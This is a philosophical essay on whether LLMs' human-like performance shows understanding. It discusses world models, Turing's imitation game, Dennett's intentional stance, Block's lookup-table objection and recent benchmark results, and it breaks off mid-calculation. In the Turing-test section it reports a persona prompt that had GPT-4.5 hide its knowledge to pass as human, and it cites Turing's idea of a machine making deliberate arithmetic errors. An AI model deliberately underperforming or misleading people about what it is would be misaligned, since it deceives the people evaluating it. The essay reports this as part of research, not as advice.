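# Does Human-Like Performance Show That an AI System Understands? World Models and the Inference from Behaviour

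## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and then usually receives further training to follow instructions and solve problems. LLMs now converse, write code, prove theorems and answer questions about everyday physics. When a person does these things, we normally conclude that the person understands something. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether the same conclusion holds for the machine. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a split between those who attribute the performance to human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities and those who attribute it to shallow pattern matching.

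In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard who tests what LLMs have learned, describes asking one in what order to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and grass so that they balance. The LLM gets this right. Vafa presumes that the question did not appear in the training data. If so, the LLM cannot simply have repeated a stored answer, and its success suggests that it has some working model of the physics.

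As evidence this is thinner than it first appears. The wording already lists the objects from top to bottom, so a system could answer by reading the list backwards, with no information at all about what rolls and what bears weight. Naming the four objects in scrambled order and asking for a stable stack would make a better test. But nobody rests the case on one question. The general argument goes like this:

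1. The system does many things that take understanding when people do them.
2. The best explanation is that it predicts from an internal model of the world.
3. A system that predicts from an internal model of the world understands the part of the world that it models.
4. So we should credit the system with understanding.

Vafa has doubts about the first half of this argument but calls it "very natural": we see a machine talk and write proofs, and we think the only way it could do so is with a mental model like ours. As an inference to the best explanation, the argument requires only that this hypothesis account for the whole evidence better than its rivals do, not that it be the only possible explanation. The inference can still fail later if someone finds a better rival.

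Some critics dispute step 1, the comparison with people. They argue that a task that requires understanding in a person may not require it in a machine with a very different history, and that the machine's failures count as evidence as much as its successes do. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, but less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. We would not expect any human contestant to get both results.

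Step 2, the inference to an internal model, draws the most varied objections. Philosophers have imagined a lookup table that stores an answer for every possible input and so would behave identically without an internal model. Other critics think that a large collection of heuristics, local rules that work in many cases, better explains the behaviour of real LLMs. Experiments can help here, and Vafa's own found accurate predictions without a coherent model behind them.

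Some people dispute step 3, the step from model to understanding, because they hold that symbols get no meaning from their relations to other symbols, however well the system arranges them. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". If she is right, an LLM could have an excellent internal model and still not understand. A more direct argument from performance to understanding, in the tradition of Alan Turing's 1950 paper and a 2026 comment in *Nature*, relies much less on steps 2 and 3.

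### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. During training, a program runs the network over existing text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the target as a product of such predictions:

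p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. To produce an answer, such as the reply to the marble question, the software picks one token using the network's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again to get the next. After the first stage of training, developers fine-tune the network on examples of the behaviour they want, and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to high-scoring outputs.

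The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, stresses that developers neither program world models into LLMs nor explicitly train them to learn any. Still, the training text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu thinks that learning to predict it may give a network implicit information about how things change. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a much stronger claim in an interview that Mitchell quotes. He said that text is "a projection of the world", and that the network that predicts it learns a compressed and usable representation of the world behind it. The opposing camp describes the process as "approximate retrieval", in which the network picks up complex statistical patterns in its training text and later applies them to new queries.

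The training procedure fits both accounts. It fixes what the network gets better at, and leaves open how the network does it.

### From Craik's small-scale model to present usage

The idea of an internal model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik started from the fact that thought can predict events. An engineer, for example, can work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building and testing it. Craik divided this into three processes: the engineer translates the external situation into symbols, reasons from these to other symbols, and translates the result back into the world, by building to the design or by recognising that a prediction has come true.

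Craik then pointed out that machines do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it added oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum followed the height of the tide at a given place. For Craik, a model was any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter. He hypothesised that the nervous system contains such models. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise.

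Craik held that every working model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object, so an error does not by itself show that an LLM has no model. The relevant evidence is where the errors occur and how many there are. The tide predictor is a problem for step 3 because it clearly predicts from a model, yet few people would say that it understands tides. Craik's claim that thinking is a kind of modelling does not imply that all modelling is thinking. Anyone who defends step 3 has to say what the tide predictor lacks, such as flexibility, breadth, or some use that the system itself makes of its predictions.

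At first, AI researchers built models into their systems by hand. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, cites the chess program that Turing designed in the late 1940s, which kept a model of the game and updated it after every move. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the system SHRDLU impressed observers in the late 1960s by answering questions about blocks on a table, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. This resembles the marble question, except that SHRDLU's programmers had supplied the model. Handmade models did not scale up to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the idea because a network might build its own model from its training.

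After its revival, the term "world model" came to cover very different things. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition. The label now includes video generators that produce realistic footage without representing actions. The survey proposes to separate these from models that predict the results of actions and so help a system decide what to do. In *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), the company World Labs similarly distinguishes renderers, which output images for people to look at, from simulators, which output a representation of the world that other programs can compute on. For example, a renderer may produce a city that looks flawless from the air but breaks down when you try to drive through it.

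### Four senses of "world model"

People who compare LLMs with humans usually have in mind something like Mitchell's description of human mental models. On her account, we have abstracted models of the physical and social worlds that reflect the causes of events and not merely correlations among them. We use these models to simulate the results of possible actions, plan in unfamiliar situations, imagine what would have happened if things had been different, and revise our beliefs with experience. We also have models of ourselves, which let us explain our own decisions. A machine might have only some of these models and abilities, so it helps to consider them separately.

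One sense of "world model" concerns the questions a system can answer, especially counterfactual ones, about what would happen if things were different. In a later essay, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell illustrates this with examples from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator that computes gravitational forces can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, which neither the map nor the orrery can do. This is a demanding sense, but a test for it needs care, because the answer to a familiar counterfactual may have been in an LLM's training data.

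A second sense asks only for a state representation, an internal encoding of how things stand now. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and sends out motor commands. Does the network encode the robot's place on a floor plan? They state the condition as an equation:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

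Here φ maps the real room directly to the simplified floor plan. In the other route, α turns the room into a camera image, f₁ turns the image into activity inside the network, and g reads the floor plan off that activity. If both routes give the same result, the network contains a world model in this sense. The function g has to be simple, for example linear, since a complicated one might compute the floor plan itself. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the floor plan directly off the camera image. Li and colleagues do not require the network to simulate any action. They also do not accept perfect accuracy as proof, because a lookup table could give the next board in tic-tac-toe without error, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game.

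In reinforcement learning, where systems learn to act by trial and reward, the term has a more exact meaning. It refers to a transition function, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given present state and action. Zhu writes it as

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ, e)

where s is the state, a the action, t the time and e the environment. Put the vacuum cleaner in front of a doorway and command it to drive forward: the function might give 95 percent to its being in the next room a moment later and 5 percent to its being stuck on the sill. A system with such a function can run through several sequences of actions internally and compare where they lead, which is very nearly Craik's organism trying out alternatives. Zhu adds a caution about LLMs, that a network can predict plausible sequences without having learned accurately what an action would bring about.

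In the last sense, a world model is a compact theory of causes, of the kind physicists would recognise. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, explain it using the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This predicted orbits very precisely, but it did not explain them and was no help with other problems. Newton's laws work from masses, velocities and forces. Kepler's ellipses follow from them, and so do the flight of a cannonball and the Moon's pull on the tides, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reserve "world model" in their opening definition for causal abstractions of this kind, which capture why something happens as well as what happens next. Someone using Kepler's ellipses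 and someone using Newton's laws could agree on every planetary position for a century, and you could tell which was which only by giving them a different problem.

A system can easily have a world model in one of these senses but not in another. A transition function could be an enormous table of cases with no law in it. You can't work out where Mars is tonight from Newton's laws without a representation of the present state. There are also other variants. Marcus, whom *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes, wants "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of things, so a network that rebuilt its representations from nothing at every step would not qualify.

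The main risk for the argument is that "world model" changes meaning between steps. Step 2 is easiest to support if the term means a state representation. Step 3 is most plausible if it means something that answers counterfactual questions and captures causes. An argument that uses the weak sense in one step and the strong sense in the other does not establish its conclusion, even if each step is true in the sense it uses. The marble question shows how much the two senses can differ. Answering it correctly requires at most a record of what rests on what, which is far less than the laws of physics.

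### What it means to credit a system

The conclusion that we "should credit" a system with understanding is also ambiguous. People often describe this as giving the machine the benefit of the doubt, which can mean three things.

They may be making a claim about the evidence, that the system probably understands given everything it does. Steps 1 to 3 support this claim, which is justified only if they hold.

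People who make the numbered argument may be proposing a rule about the burden of proof, under which a system that performs well enough counts as understanding until someone shows otherwise. Criminal courts similarly presume defendants innocent until proven guilty, but an acquittal is not a finding of innocence. We choose where to place a burden of proof based on fairness or on which mistake would be worse, and the argument gives no reason to place it on either side.

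Or they may mean a practical way of dealing with the system. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, note that we cannot observe understanding in other people either. We attribute it to them because this lets us predict what they will do without considering the complicated machinery underneath. A programmer who asks an LLM to fix a bug may likewise do best to assume that it has understood the request, and to word the next message accordingly. Someone who thinks the evidential claim is false can sensibly do the same. So the usefulness of talking this way, which few people who work with these systems would deny, is weak support for the claim that they really understand.

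Saying that a system understands is also different from saying that it is intelligent or conscious. Understanding something requires at least the ability to use, explain and extend what one says about it in new cases; some philosophers add conditions about the inner process, contact with the world or experience. Understanding is always of something, and it can be partial. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe image recognition systems that appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes, and LLMs that appear to have some understanding of language. Calling a system intelligent is a broader judgement about how well it copes across tasks. For Tenenbaum, intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world and choose actions flexibly to suit one's goals. Mice have that capacity without language, and he warns that we tend to mistake fluency for intelligence,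 in people as well as in machines.

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott argues that research on language understanding needs a definition of understanding that leaves out consciousness, much as we can define parsing a sentence without asking whether the parser feels anything. Some disagree because they think only a conscious system can understand.

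## The case for inferring understanding from performance

When the first computers were built, people already objected that a machine cannot think unless it is conscious. Turing (1950) tried to answer this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and his answer is still the core of the case for judging machines by what they do.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, but the interrogator may raise any subject, and Turing's sample questions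 include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing admitted that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A machine could think very differently from people, and the interrogator would identify it at once. He called this objection very strong but said it would not matter if a machine succeeded anyway. Failing the game is therefore only weak evidence that a machine doesn't think, and the dispute is about what success would show.

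The objection from consciousness came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that another person thinks only by being that person. This is solipsism, which hardly anyone wants to hold. Turing writes that instead of arguing about it forever, we usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". If Jefferson applies the convention to his colleagues because of what they say and do, he needs a reason not to apply it to a machine that says and does the same. According to this parity argument, we should judge machines by the behavioural evidence we accept for other people.

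Turing's dilemma leaves out a third position, that we might believe in other minds partly because other people have brains and childhoods like our own. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives roughly this answer to present-day defenders of parity. But Turing also had a more constructive reply, which does not depend on solipsism. Examiners already use a version of the game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines a machine that has written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine agrees but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick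 wouldn't mind the comparison, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

A machine that had merely stored a sonnet could not answer like this. Each reply combines metre, connotation and common knowledge to answer a challenge that is not in the poem, which is close to the minimum we require for understanding. An examiner today would need a different poem, because this exchange is famous and an LLM has very probably been trained on it, but the method still works because the examiner can always think of another question.

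### When behaviour is all there is to it

Someone might judge a system by its behaviour for two different reasons. They might think that understanding is just behaving in the right way, or that behaviour is evidence of understanding, though it can mislead, as smoke is evidence of fire.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle is the usual example of someone who held that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers, Kenny Easwaran finds it natural to read Turing similarly, as saying that intelligence consists in producing behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues instead that Turing replaced the question about intelligence, and would say of an LLM only that it passes a Turing test, "period, full stop". Turing's text favours Rapaport's reading, because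 Turing considers the question "can machines think?" meaningless and so is not offering a definition of thinking.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the most developed account in this family. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you work out its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how you can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs, and that there is no further fact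 about belief to discover.

This sounds far too generous, and Dennett adds conditions. The strategy has to give us predictive power that we did not have before. He considers a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that, and we made up the beliefs to fit.

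The success also has to be a fact about the system, not a result of our ignorance. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a woman take a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human observer predicts that a car will pull up within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn of the steering wheel. Unless they see the couple as having plans, they miss the real pattern that countless different movements would have led to the same dinner.

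Dennett's last condition concerns a system's internal organisation. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its "belief" a belief about heat. Suppose we add a camera that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs with the same internal organisation. Eventually we can interpret its states in practically only one way, as being about heat in this room. So a system must have a complex internal organisation to pass even a purely behavioural test, because nothing simple could produce so much appropriate behaviour.

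An LLM does well by some of these standards and poorly by others. When it repairs a program, you can often predict which file it will change by asking what someone who had read the error message would conclude, and nobody could make that prediction from the weights. Its internal states also seem to play many roles, since what it writes about boilers has to fit with what it writes about fuel, winter and Winnipeg. But a text-only system has one narrow link to the world, while the improved thermostat has several. The strategy also sometimes fails. Dennett says that where people contradict themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. An LLM that gives opposite answers to two wordings of a question is in that position, so on his view it would have definite beliefs on some subjects and none on others.

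Someone who accepts an account of this kind can conclude that a system understands from its behaviour alone, without also claiming that it has an internal world model. But the account also implies that any system with the right behaviour understands, even a lookup table. Many people find this so implausible that they prefer to treat behaviour only as evidence of understanding.

### Performance as evidence

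The fullest recent statement of the evidential view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* which argues that it does. The comment uses a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. People are the paradigm case, and a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence however well it calculates. The definition requires both breadth, meaning ability across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each.

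Much of the comment argues that this does not require a machine to know everything or master every field, since no human does, or to work as a brain does. It does not require a body either, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that this last argument fits poorly with the definition: if the standard is nearly everything that humans can do, moving about competently might well be part of it. Hawking also grew up with a working body. The objection weakens the claim that LLMs are "general" more than the claim that they understand, say, algebra.

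The positive argument judges machines by the same kind of evidence we use for people. We infer other people's understanding from how they converse and solve problems, and although no single test is conclusive, evidence accumulates. The comment, as Erika Johnson describes it for the University of California, sorts this evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make, so it would be odd to demand them of a machine before calling it intelligent. According to the comment, the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers. Its lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, concludes conditionally that "insofar as individual humans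 possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on what the rival explanations predict. Critics who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" hold that they only recombine patterns from their training text. If this claim is definite, it predicts that LLMs will fail on really new problems. When they succeed on such problems, that is evidence that they have some general ability rather than only recombining patterns. A critic can reply that sufficiently clever recombination would solve new problems too, but then the recombination hypothesis no longer excludes anything, and it becomes hard to see how it differs from the hypothesis of general ability.

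Chen and colleagues complain that sceptics set a harder requirement each time a system meets the last one. Turing anticipated this. He expected people to tell him that a machine could never do some particular thing. If he then described a method by which a machine could do it, they would be unimpressed, because they would think that the method, which had to be mechanical, was "really rather base".

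The complaint is fair against anyone who cannot name a result that would change their mind, but not against sceptics in general, because people sometimes learn from a success that the test was a poor one. Turing included chess among his sample questions, and hardly anyone now thinks that a program understands much because it plays chess well. Some sceptics have also committed themselves to predictions. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who say that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted until "the heat death of the universe". Today's leading systems do not cleanly test that prediction, because their developers also train them on images and by reinforcement learning.

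### The glass and the pillow

The *Nature* comment considers the objection that LLMs lack world models. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to answer counterfactual questions. If you ask an LLM what happens when you drop a glass or a pillow on a hard floor, it will tell you that the glass shatters and the pillow doesn't. By their standard, it has a world model, at least of things like this.

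The example of the glass and the pillow is no stronger than that of the marble and the beach ball. The training text must contain thousands of mentions of broken glasses and none of shattered pillows, so an LLM could get this right by association. It would be more informative to ask what happens to a glass inside a pillowcase that someone swings against a wall, and then to keep changing the details as Turing's examiner does. LLMs often handle such variations well, so the choice of example is a minor fault.

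The definition is a bigger problem. If having a world model just means being able to answer counterfactual questions, then a world model cannot explain that ability. Defining the term this way makes the claim that LLMs have world models easy to test from outside. But step 2 of the numbered argument needs the model to be something inside the system that produces the answers. Under the comment's definition that step is unnecessary, but meeting the definition doesn't show what is inside the system.

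### From general intelligence to understanding

The comment's conclusion is about general intelligence, and how close that is to understanding depends on what understanding requires. If understanding is the ability to use, explain and extend what one says in new cases, the two are close. Explaining a proof and applying it elsewhere are cognitive tasks, so a system that does almost all such tasks at an expert's level does these too. You would still have to check each subject separately, because a generally intelligent system could fail to understand a particular one, such as knitting.

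If understanding also requires a certain kind of inner process, the defender has to argue that no other process could plausibly produce so wide a range of successes. A world model in the stronger, internal sense would support that argument. If understanding requires experience, or contact with the things one talks about, more test results of the same kind will not be enough, and the defender has to argue either that LLMs meet this condition or that it is mistaken. Chen and colleagues mostly argue that the condition is mistaken, by asking whether we would impose it on a person, a brain in a vat or an alien that spoke to us by radio.

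### What it takes to predict text

Ilya Sutskever's claim that learning to predict text teaches a network about the world has some mathematics in its favour. In standard notation, the average penalty that a network receives for its predictions is

average loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where p stands for the real probabilities of the next token, given the text so far, and q for the network's. H(p) is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove, because a writer could have continued in several ways. D(p ‖ q) is the additional penalty for the difference between the network's probabilities and the real ones, and it is zero only when they match. Training can reduce nothing but D. So any fact that affects what people write next is worth learning, if the network is able to learn it.

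A network that has learned only what shop receipts look like will predict a currency sign and a plausible number for the last line. To predict the actual total, it has to add up the prices. Predicting the next move in the record of a chess game, or an offended friend's reply in a novel, similarly takes more than knowing what such texts look like. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, Sutskever says the network learns about people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations", among other things. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued in interviews that it makes no sense to dismiss LLMs as mere predictors of the next word, because predicting it really well requires understanding what came before.

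This is a good argument against saying that a system "merely" predicts text, since a system that achieves a simple objective need not be simple itself. As an argument for world models, it has a gap, because it describes the limit in which D reaches zero, and no real network reaches that limit. A network can reduce D a long way through grammar, stock phrases and rules of thumb, and the equation does not show when these stop helping. Also, p describes what people write, including their mistakes and lies, so the perfect predictor would primarily model writers, and would model the world only to the extent that writers describe it correctly.

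In a 2022 survey that Mitchell reports, specialists in language processing split almost evenly on whether some models trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The systems have changed so much since then that a new survey might produce quite different results.

### The Turing test in practice

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The systems were three LLMs and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

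| System | Instructions | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | rule-based | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no persona | 21% |

In both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human significantly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. They therefore chose it more often than they chose the actual human.

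The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games. The instructions told the LLM to use some slang, leave off full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. They doubled GPT-4.5's score by hiding its knowledge, and can hardly have made it understand twice as much. Interrogators were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something that an AI would know. Turing thought that a machine playing the game would also hide its ability, by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by a hundred.

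GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast even without the persona. Interrogators were right 64 percent of the time, below his threshold of 70 percent. But they were right only 77 percent of the time against ELIZA, which nobody credits with understanding, and some chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. A threshold of 70 percent is therefore easy to meet.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. They do not think simple tricks alone can explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. I would give this argument less weight than they do when the conversation is small talk, as it was in 61 percent of games. Only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of questioning that Turing had in mind. Rapaport takes from Dennett a distinction between friendly conversation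 and "aggressive probing" by an expert, and these five-minute chats were mostly friendly. They support the lowest of the *Nature* comment's three tiers but provide little evidence about the expert tier.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Results from 2026 are much better evidence, because the problems are hard and many are new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI had already made a stronger claim for an earlier model. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades. If the proof is sound, it is strong evidence against simple retrieval, since nobody had written down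 a solution to retrieve. It is weaker evidence against the view that an LLM combines known techniques in new ways, though mathematicians often do that too.

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The system has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan effective actions. The benchmark therefore comes close to directly testing whether a system can form a model of a small new world.

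GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the LLM to the game and determines how much of its earlier work it gets back at each turn. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse them.

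Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The article also warns against the widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still about eightfold.

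As evidence of understanding, the Standard score is better for comparing one company's model with another's. For comparing a model with people, I think there is a good case for using the score with the adapter, since human players remember their own reasoning and nothing in the description of the adapter suggests that it supplies the rules of a game. That higher score belongs to the LLM and the adapter together, so anyone who uses it should say that they are crediting the combined system.

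ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, so it did not win simply by trying everything. ARC Prize describes Astra as turning unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. These rules support step 2 of the argument in a way that a test score cannot, because researchers can read them and check them against the game. Researchers would still have to find out whether the written rules determine Astra's moves, for instance by altering one and watching what Astra does next.

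## The objection that a lookup table could give the same answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even a perfect record of sensible answers would not guarantee that a machine is intelligent. His example is an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a stored list. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. A machine without any thought doesn't understand anything, so the argument also applies to understanding.

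### The definition Block attacks

Block first improves the view he wants to refute. If being intelligent simply meant passing Turing's test, the test could never be wrong, but it can be. A judge may reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical, or accept a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA worked mainly by spotting keywords and returning stock phrases, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

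Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He also replaces actual performance with capacity, because a paralysed person, or someone who prefers to play dumb, can still be intelligent. He then defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A system that does well on a lucky run of easy questions qualifies only if it would also have replied sensibly to anything else the questioner might have said.

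This definition survives the perfect-actor objection, a standard objection to behaviourism. Someone could pretend perfectly to be in pain without feeling any, so pain can't just be pain behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, so Block needed a different counterexample.

### A machine that stores every conversation

Consider all the strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has finitely many words. Now imagine that a huge team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They record these strings on a tape, and the machine uses it as follows:

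1. The questioner types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The questioner types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The tape contains a sensible continuation for whatever the questioner types, so no question can expose the machine. The team would record longer strings for a two-hour test, and the same method works for any length fixed in advance. Block also describes a smaller version, a tree that stores one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each possible response to that reply, and so on.

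This machine is intelligent by the improved definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that all the brilliance in his play comes from the grandmasters.

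Copying is only part of the problem. In a footnote, Block imagines that the same machine came into existence by a cosmic accident. It would have no programmers to echo, but it would be just as stupid, because all it does is match strings. He thinks it lacks a "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits that he can't say much more than this. But he thinks he can reject the behavioural definition of intelligence without having a better one, just as you could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive.

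### What the machine does and does not prove

Block holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation while only one of them is intelligent, so sensible behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence.

Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not count as intelligent, so minds unlike ours can still qualify. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

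Nor does it follow that behaviour is weak evidence of intelligence. Block accepts that we normally judge a system's intelligence by what it can do, and adds only that this can mislead us. How much we should worry depends on how likely the misleading cases are. Write B for the sensible behaviour, U for the hypothesis that the system understands, and T for the hypothesis that it is a full lookup table. Then

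P(U | B) / P(T | B) = [P(B | U) / P(B | T)] × [P(U) / P(T)]

A full lookup table would be certain to give sensible answers, so sensible answers can't favour the hypothesis that a system understands over the hypothesis that it is a table. But if the table hypothesis had practically zero probability before anyone asked a question, its probability remains negligible compared with that of any explanation that had a serious chance to begin with. The possibility of such a table refutes the claim that understanding is nothing but behaviour. It barely weakens the claim that behaviour is good evidence of understanding, provided that nobody could actually build the table.

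### How large the table would be

Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words and consider strings of 500 words, about a page of text. There are 10,000 ways to fill each place, so the number of strings is

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

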